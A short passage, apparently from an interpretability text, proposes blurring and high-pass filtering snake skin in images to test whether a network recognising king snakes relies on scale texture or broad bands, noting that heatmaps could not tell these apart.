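At this setting, blurring only the skin on the snake's body, as proposed earlier for the sidewinder, would remove small scales almost completely and keep broad bands. To test the opposite, researchers could subtract the blurred skin from the original and add back the original skin's average colour, which would remove most of the bands and keep the scales.

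If a network still recognised king snakes without their scales but not without their bands, it would depend on the skin but not on the scales. A heatmap could look the same whether the network relied on scales or bands, and smoothing the whole skin could reduce accuracy by the same amount.
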